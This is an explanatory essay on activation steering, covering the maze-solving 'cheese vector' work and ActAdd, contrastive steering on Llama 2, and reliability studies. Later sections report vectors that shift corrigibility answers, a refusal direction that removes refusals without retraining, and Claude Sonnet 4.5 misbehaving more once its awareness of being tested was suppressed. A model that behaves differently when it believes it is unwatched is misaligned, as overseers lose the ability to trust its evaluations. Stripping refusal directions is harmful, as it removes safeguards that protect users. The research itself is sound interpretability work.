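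Turner then tried moving the signal by hand. He chose a destination in the maze and set a single activation in channel 55, at the matching point on the grid, to +5.5, about nine times its usual value at the cheese. The mouse often went there and ignored the real cheese. Turner hadn't recorded a forecast for this experiment, but readers had disagreed about whether something similar was possible. One gave a 75 per cent chance that no easy edit could send the mouse to a range of destinations in at least three quarters of mazes, while another gave 7 per cent.

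Mini and colleagues measured how well this worked with the cheese removed. For a destination *t* steps away, they took the geometric mean of the probabilities of making the right move at each step:

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

For the edit to channel 55, this averaged 0.647 over all the squares in 13×13 mazes. Setting one activation to +1.0 in each of the 11 channels raised it to 0.695. These numbers aren't success rates, since a mouse with a 0.647 chance of making the correct move at each step would complete a ten-step path without a mistake about 1.3 per cent of the time, though it might still arrive after a detour.

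The edits worked best for destinations near the route from the start to the top-right corner. With edits to the seven most effective channels, the score fell from about 0.9 on that route to less than 0.3 at 25 steps away from it. The score was also lower in larger mazes. When a reader of *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the team's March 2023 post about the results, asked about sending the mouse to the other corners of the largest mazes, Turner guessed that editing about 11 activations would succeed roughly 50 per cent of the time for the top left and 14 per cent for the bottom right. Putting real cheese at the destination worked better than any of the edits, so the network probably has other ways of tracking cheese that the team didn't find.

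### Did the team find shards?

Turner considered channel 55 part of the mouse's motivation. One commenter asked why, since the channel might only encode a belief about where the cheese is. Turner replied that any motivation must be made of simple operations that don't look like motivations, and that he meant the whole circuit that draws the mouse to the cheese.

That is reasonable, but the commenter's distinction still matters. Editing channel 55 changes where the network registers cheese, but it doesn't explain why the network goes to the cheese in one maze and the corner in another, which is what shards are supposed to explain. The cheese vector has the same limitation if it mainly hides the cheese from the network. The top-right vector is better evidence for a goal that can vary in strength, although it's odd that the team could strengthen this goal but not weaken it.

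Turner also argued that the results refute the common view that reinforcement learning selects whichever policies earn the most reward, with other factors only breaking ties. In training, the cheese could be anywhere in a 5×5 region, so going to the corner wouldn't have been enough to earn full reward, yet the mouse learned to be drawn there. A commenter doubted that anyone held this view, since it implies that networks would always memorize their training data. A single rule such as "go to the top right, then to any cheese nearby" would also have earned full reward in training, and would produce much of the same behaviour in new mazes. Richard Ngo's complaint about shard theory also applies here, because anyone who thinks of networks as bundles of heuristics would expect something similar.

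The team described a fairly simple objective that might explain the two best-supported effects. Under this objective, the mouse would value reaching the cheese and being near the top right at each step, would prefer to get both sooner, and would not know that the cheese ends the game. Grietzer and Turner doubted that this would fit the data, but they hadn't tested it.

Another commenter thought the mouse might not be very capable. He offered to bet at even odds that DreamerV3, a stronger learning algorithm that builds a model of its environment, would produce an agent that found the cheese in over 90 per cent of new mazes. Turner said this would somewhat surprise him, and pointed out that the mouse almost never failed in training and that even a network trained with cheese in a 15×15 region sometimes went to the corner instead.

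A small network like this can show that training sometimes produces an agent that pursues different things in different situations, but not how common this is. The 14 related networks don't show that either, because they have the same architecture and play the same game. The analysis covers networks that had finished training, so it doesn't show reinforcement building a shard. The mouse is most drawn to cheese in mazes that resemble the ones it trained on. Shard theory predicts this, but many other accounts of how networks generalize would too.

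### Later work on planning and goals

More recent research has found that some game-playing networks plan ahead. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents the first evidence of this from the internals of an agent trained without a built-in model of its environment. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. It forms plans internally, and altering those plans changes its behavior.

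Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues worked out much of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). Some channels mark the squares where a box or the agent will later move in a particular direction. The network extends these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and prunes any that run into obstacles. By editing the channels, the researchers could make the agent take a different move of their choosing 88.1 per cent of the time. They also multiplied the strength of the path-extending connections by 1.4, which allowed an agent trained on 10×10 boards to solve a 40×40 level.

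This explanation goes further than the maze study because it covers how the network finds a route as well as where it represents its target. It also shows that reinforcement learning can produce planning towards distant targets as well as attraction to nearby ones. But the Sokoban network has a memory and runs its layers several times before each move, so the mouse may well not plan in the same way. The Sokoban results also don't rule out an agent having several goals, since it could plan towards whichever one is active.

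*Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (2024) reports that simple classifiers, given the activations of another maze network, could detect with about 99 per cent accuracy whether there was cheese at a particular position. They could do this even from the first layer, which has barely processed the picture, so their accuracy is weak evidence of whether the network has a goal.

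*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests with a search for internal representations, as Turner's team did, but studies a language model navigating a grid. The model's activations encoded a rough map that included its own position and the goal, and its moves were broadly consistent with this map. After the model reasoned about what to do, its activations encoded less information about the map and more about its next move.

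## Experiments on steering language models

Turner was thinking about language models while his team was still studying mazes. In January 2023, when he had seen the cheese vector work in only a few mazes, he gave a 60 per cent chance that the same arithmetic could quickly remove or change a language model's values without retraining. He lowered this to 35 per cent on 4 March because several other vectors had failed in the mazes. Five days later, he raised it to 65 per cent after new results and after learning of related research.

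When Turner published the top-right vector, he conjectured that techniques this simple could "deeply modify a range of alignment-relevant model properties". For example, researchers might record a model's activations on prompts that lead to nice replies and on prompts that lead to nasty ones, subtract the second from the first, and add the resulting "niceness vector" whenever the model runs. He again asked readers for forecasts, and one gave a 90 per cent chance that at least one such vector would work in a language model and a 25 per cent chance that working edits would be hard to make without badly damaging the model's abilities.

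Shard theory gives a reason to expect such edits to work. If different situations activate different goals in a network, its activations should carry information about which goal is active, and changing those activations might activate another goal. The edits could only bring out goals that the network had already learned in training.

### How activation addition works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next one. The team started with GPT-2-XL, a 2019 OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. For each token, the model keeps a residual stream, a vector of 1,600 numbers that every layer reads from and adds to.

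Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Activation Addition*, make a steering vector from two short prompts. The method, ActAdd for short, has six steps:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in the desired property, such as "Love" and "Hate".
2. Pad the shorter prompt with spaces until both have the same number of tokens. GPT-2-XL splits "Hate" into "H" and "ate", so "Love" needs one space.
3. Run the model on each prompt and record the residual streams just before a chosen layer.
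4. Subtract the second recording from the first, position by position.
5. Multiply the difference by a coefficient, c.
6. Run the model on the user's prompt as far as the same layer, add the result to the streams of the first few tokens, and let the model continue.

At each position where the team adds the vector, the new stream is

h′ = h + c × (h₊ − h₋)

Suppose each stream held only two numbers and each steering prompt were a single token. If "Love" gives (3, 1) and "Hate" gives (1, 2), the difference is (2, −1), and a coefficient of 5 makes it (10, −5). If the stream for the user's first word is (4, 6), adding the two gives (14, 1), which is passed to the remaining layers. Later tokens draw on the streams of earlier ones, so the change can affect everything the model writes afterward.

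With this vector, GPT-2-XL continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". Adding "Love" without subtracting "Hate" was much less effective, even with a coefficient of 10. The subtraction probably helps because it cancels much of what the two recordings share, which is unrelated to love.

### Choosing the scale

The right coefficient depends partly on the residual stream's existing length, or norm. Turner and Stefan Heimersheim found that in GPT-2-XL this norm grows roughly exponentially from layer to layer. Between layers 5 and 41 it grows by about 4.5 per cent per layer, or almost fivefold in total.

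They favour the explanation that each layer works on a copy of the stream rescaled to a standard length. The rescaling makes it hard to determine how much a layer should subtract to erase old information, but the layer can outweigh that information by writing something bigger. In support of this, they found that the attention weights, which move information between tokens, grow at about the same rate as the attention layers' output. In some other models, however, the norm falls in the later layers.

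Because of this growth, a vector of fixed length has less influence the later the layer at which it is added. At 4.5 per cent per layer, the stream becomes about 1.85 times as long between layers 6 and 20, so a vector would have to lengthen by the same factor to keep its relative size. ActAdd largely avoids the problem by recording the vector at the layer where it will be added. When the team moved an "Anger" minus "Calm" vector from layer 2 to layer 20, they had to multiply it by about 2.9 to match the size of one recorded at layer 20. It still worked less well than that vector, so the layers in between must do more than amplify it.

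At layer 20, this vector was about as long as the stream with a coefficient of only 1. The team used a coefficient of 10 and was surprised that the model still wrote coherently. They couldn't explain why a coefficient of 2,000 also gave readable text while a coefficient of 100 on a wedding vector produced gibberish.

### The GPT-2-XL results

Turner, Monte MacDiarmid, David Udell, Lisa Thiergart and Ulisse Mini published their first results in May 2023. One vector made the model write that Barack Obama was born in a secret CIA prison. Another, built from sentences that placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome and in France, made it send visitors to the Vatican or Florence. After about an hour of trying, the team hadn't found a vector that made the model speak French. They also failed to give it a conditional instruction to follow the word "goose" with a special phrase.

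These examples make the method look somewhat better than it was, because the team usually showed the best of three attempts, and the best of 30 for the opening "Love" example. They therefore also measured perplexity, which is lower when a text is more predictable to a model. They asked GPT-4 to write about the wedding and shipping industries, then added a "weddings" vector to GPT-2-XL at layer 16.

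The vector reduced perplexity on wedding sentences to 0.875 times its usual value and left it almost unchanged on the others, at 0.994 times. Putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence instead gave ratios of 0.890 on wedding sentences and 1.132 on the others. This is good evidence that the vector does something different from inserting a word. It doesn't show that steering works better than prompting, since anyone who wanted text about weddings would write a better prompt than the single word "weddings".

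The vector made unrelated sentences less predictable if the team added it before layer 9, or at layer 16 with a coefficient above about 3. Some of the more striking demonstrations used larger coefficients, and the team thought some of these probably damaged the model's abilities.

### The paper and its later versions

The first version of the paper appeared in August 2023, with Gavin Leech as an additional author. It included a test of general knowledge on ConceptNet, a set of nearly 30,000 sentences with a missing word. Adding the wedding vector barely changed how often the model's top guesses included the right word. This is some evidence that the vector left the model's general knowledge intact, but the team hadn't tested its effect on reasoning.

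Juan Vazquez joined later and ran the sentiment and toxicity experiments on two Meta models, OPT (2022) and Llama 3 (2024). These results came after Turner had left CHAI. By October 2024, the paper had a new title, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*.

In the sentiment test, a model had to continue a film review with the opposite sentiment, and a separate classifier judged whether it succeeded. The paper compares ActAdd with ordinary prompting and two methods that alter the model's choice of each next token. FUDGE does this with a trained classifier, while PREADD exaggerates the effect of an added prompt. Disfluency is perplexity measured by a GPT-3 model, so lower is better.

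| Method | Negative to positive | Disfluency | Positive to negative | Disfluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, unsteered | 44.5% | 9.4 | 17.5% | 9.0 |
| OPT, prompting | 36.5% | 50.9 | 30.7% | 53.5 |
| OPT, ActAdd | 56.4% | 21.0 | 43.2% | 24.2 |
| OPT, PREADD | 62.4% | 67.1 | 63.1% | 68.4 |
| FUDGE | 55.1% | 22.7 | 53.2% | 25.1 |
| Llama 3, unsteered | 41.7% | 6.1 | 13.8% | 5.8 |
| Llama 3, ActAdd | 66.9% | 15.2 | 26.8% | 8.6 |

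Turner and colleagues describe the negative-to-positive result as the best so far, but that claim depends on using the newer Llama 3. On OPT, PREADD changed the sentiment more often than ActAdd in both directions, though its text was far less fluent. Some of the scores for competing methods come from an earlier paper that used different settings to generate text. ActAdd therefore seems competitive, with a good balance between control and fluency, but not clearly the best.

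They make a similar claim for detoxification. The models continued 1,000 prompts from a standard test, and an automatic tool scored the continuations for toxicity.

### Who invented steering vectors?

The name "steering vector" comes from Subramani, Suresh and Peters's 2022 paper *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*. They took a small version of GPT-2, kept its weights fixed and chose a target sentence. They then used gradient descent to adjust a random vector until adding it to the model's activations made the model produce that sentence. This worked almost perfectly for sentences from novels, news, film dialogue and Wikipedia.

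Subramani and colleagues had already used arithmetic on these vectors to change the sentiment of a language model's output. They averaged the vectors for 100 positive restaurant reviews, did the same for 100 negative ones, and subtracted the negative average from the positive one. Adding the result to the vector for "the desserts were very bland" made the model call the desserts "very tasty". Turner's team added a way to get the vectors by running the model on a pair of prompts, with no optimization, which made it possible to try a new idea in minutes.

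The vector arithmetic is older still. In 2013, researchers showed that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen", and by 2016 others were adding a "smile vector" to make generated faces smile. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues independently steered a language model towards truthful answers by shifting activations in selected parts of its attention layers. They needed labelled true and false answers to find these parts. Evan Hernandez and colleagues edited facts with vectors they had found by optimization.

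Turner and Cloud, who now run Team Shard together, credit the team with pioneering steering vectors for language models. That is too generous unless it refers only to the optimization-free version. The ActAdd paper credits Subramani's and Hernandez's groups with pioneering activation engineering. Turner has also said, more fairly, that he popularized steering vectors. He has complained that researchers cite the maze and GPT-2 work too little.

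### Llama 2

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues published the main follow-up, *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, in December 2023. Turner had joined Google DeepMind the month before, but the paper still lists him at CHAI. The researchers noted that ActAdd didn't work consistently across behaviours or prompts. They replaced its single pair of prompts with hundreds of pairs. Each pair contained the same multiple-choice question, once with the answer that showed a behaviour and once with the opposite answer. They averaged the differences in activations between the paired prompts and added the result to the model's activations at every token after the user's prompt.

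They tested seven behaviours on Meta's Llama 2 Chat models, including corrigibility, or willingness to let people correct or change the model. On 50 new questions, the 13-billion-parameter model gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57. Subtracting the corrigibility vector lowered this to 0.45, and adding the vector raised it to 0.83. A system prompt asking for corrigible behaviour raised it to 0.79, and the prompt and vector together raised it to 0.93. The method was less successful with sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Adding the sycophancy vector lowered the average probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.60.

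Panickssery and colleagues also fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on the same questions. Steering the fine-tuned model shifted its behaviour further in both directions for three of the seven behaviours. Scores on a broad test of knowledge barely changed. These results are much closer to Turner's original forecast than the text about weddings was. However, choosing a corrigible answer in a quiz is weak evidence of how a model would behave if someone actually tried to change it.

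### The negative result on Gemini

At Google DeepMind, Kurzeja and Turner tried to use steering to make Gemini more factual. The Llama 2 method had done well on Gemini 1.0, but early evidence suggested that it didn't carry over to Gemini 1.5. They switched to BiDPO, which trains a vector to make correct answers more likely when added and less likely when subtracted. They used 256 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and compared the vector with putting all 256 questions and answers in the prompt and with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute.

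| Method | Gain on first version of Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gain on second version |
|---|---|---|
| 256 examples in the prompt | 4 points | 20 points |
| Steering vector | 16 points | 17.6 points |
| LoRA | 17.8 points | at least 20 points |
| LoRA and steering vector | 19 points | no more than LoRA alone |

The vector worked about equally well on both versions, but the second was much better at learning from examples in its prompt. Even on the first version, the extra gain from combining steering with LoRA was within the margin of error.

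Other encouraging signs disappeared. On another test, the vector had seemed to raise the detection of made-up answers from 25 to 56 per cent, but the researchers then discovered that the correct answers were mislabelled. A Google team had strongly preferred steering to a system prompt for its own application, but preferred the system prompt once the new model arrived. The researchers also came to doubt that TruthfulQA measures truthfulness, since a vector might just make the model better at spotting patterns in the questions.

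Kurzeja and Turner called the result "largely negative" and ended the project. The result is strong evidence against using steering to raise benchmark scores when prompting is available. It is weaker evidence about using steering to change behaviours that are hard to prompt for. Turner's forecast was also about simple subtraction, which is a different method from BiDPO.

### Reliability

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) extended the Llama 2 tests to a much wider range of behaviours. For every behaviour, the effect varied widely between inputs, and on some inputs the vector pushed the model in the wrong direction. Average results can hide this variation.

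*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compared seven ways of writing the prompts used to make a vector. All seven worked on average and none was clearly best, but each often had the opposite of the intended effect on individual inputs. Steering worked better when the differences between paired activations pointed in similar directions, as Braun (2026) also reports in a closely related thesis. For example, differences of (2, 1) and (2, −1) average to (2, 0), which keeps their larger component, while differences of (2, 1) and (−2, 1) average to (0, 1), which loses it. If a behaviour has no consistent direction in the model's activations, more examples won't produce a good vector.

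Steering can also change other behaviours unintentionally. *SteeringControl* (2025) introduced a benchmark for such side effects, citing earlier evidence that steering a model's refusals can make its answers less truthful. One possible remedy is to move activations along the curved shape of the model's usual activations instead of in a straight line. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, a 2026 conference paper, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues test whether this produces more natural behaviour.

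### Uses, and the forecast in hindsight

Laboratories have mostly found steering useful for studying models. In 2024, Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a demonstration in which it altered Claude's activations so that the model kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic made more practical use of steering in 2025, while testing Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model often recognized that it was being tested, so researchers used steering to suppress the internal representations involved, and in some cases it then misbehaved more. A prompt can't easily replace steering here, because telling a model that it isn't being tested may make it suspicious.

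This use depends on finding a steering strength that changes the model's behaviour without making it incompetent. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* argues that the range of usable strengths could shrink as models get better at recovering from weak interventions, until no strength works.

Turner later summed up his January 2023 forecast as a 60 per cent chance that the technique would be a "big deal" for language models. It has been a big deal as a research tool, with dozens of papers following in 2023 and 2024. His original wording was about quickly changing a model's values, which is harder to judge. The best evidence for that is probably from Andy Arditi and colleagues, who in 2024 averaged the difference in activations between refusals and other replies. Adding or removing the resulting vector greatly changed how often models refused requests, with no retraining. Refusal is relevant to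 alignment, but a model that refuses less may still have the same values. Turner had also written in early 2023 that whether the technique would work "well or deeply or reliably" was another question, and the results on reliability have mostly been disappointing.
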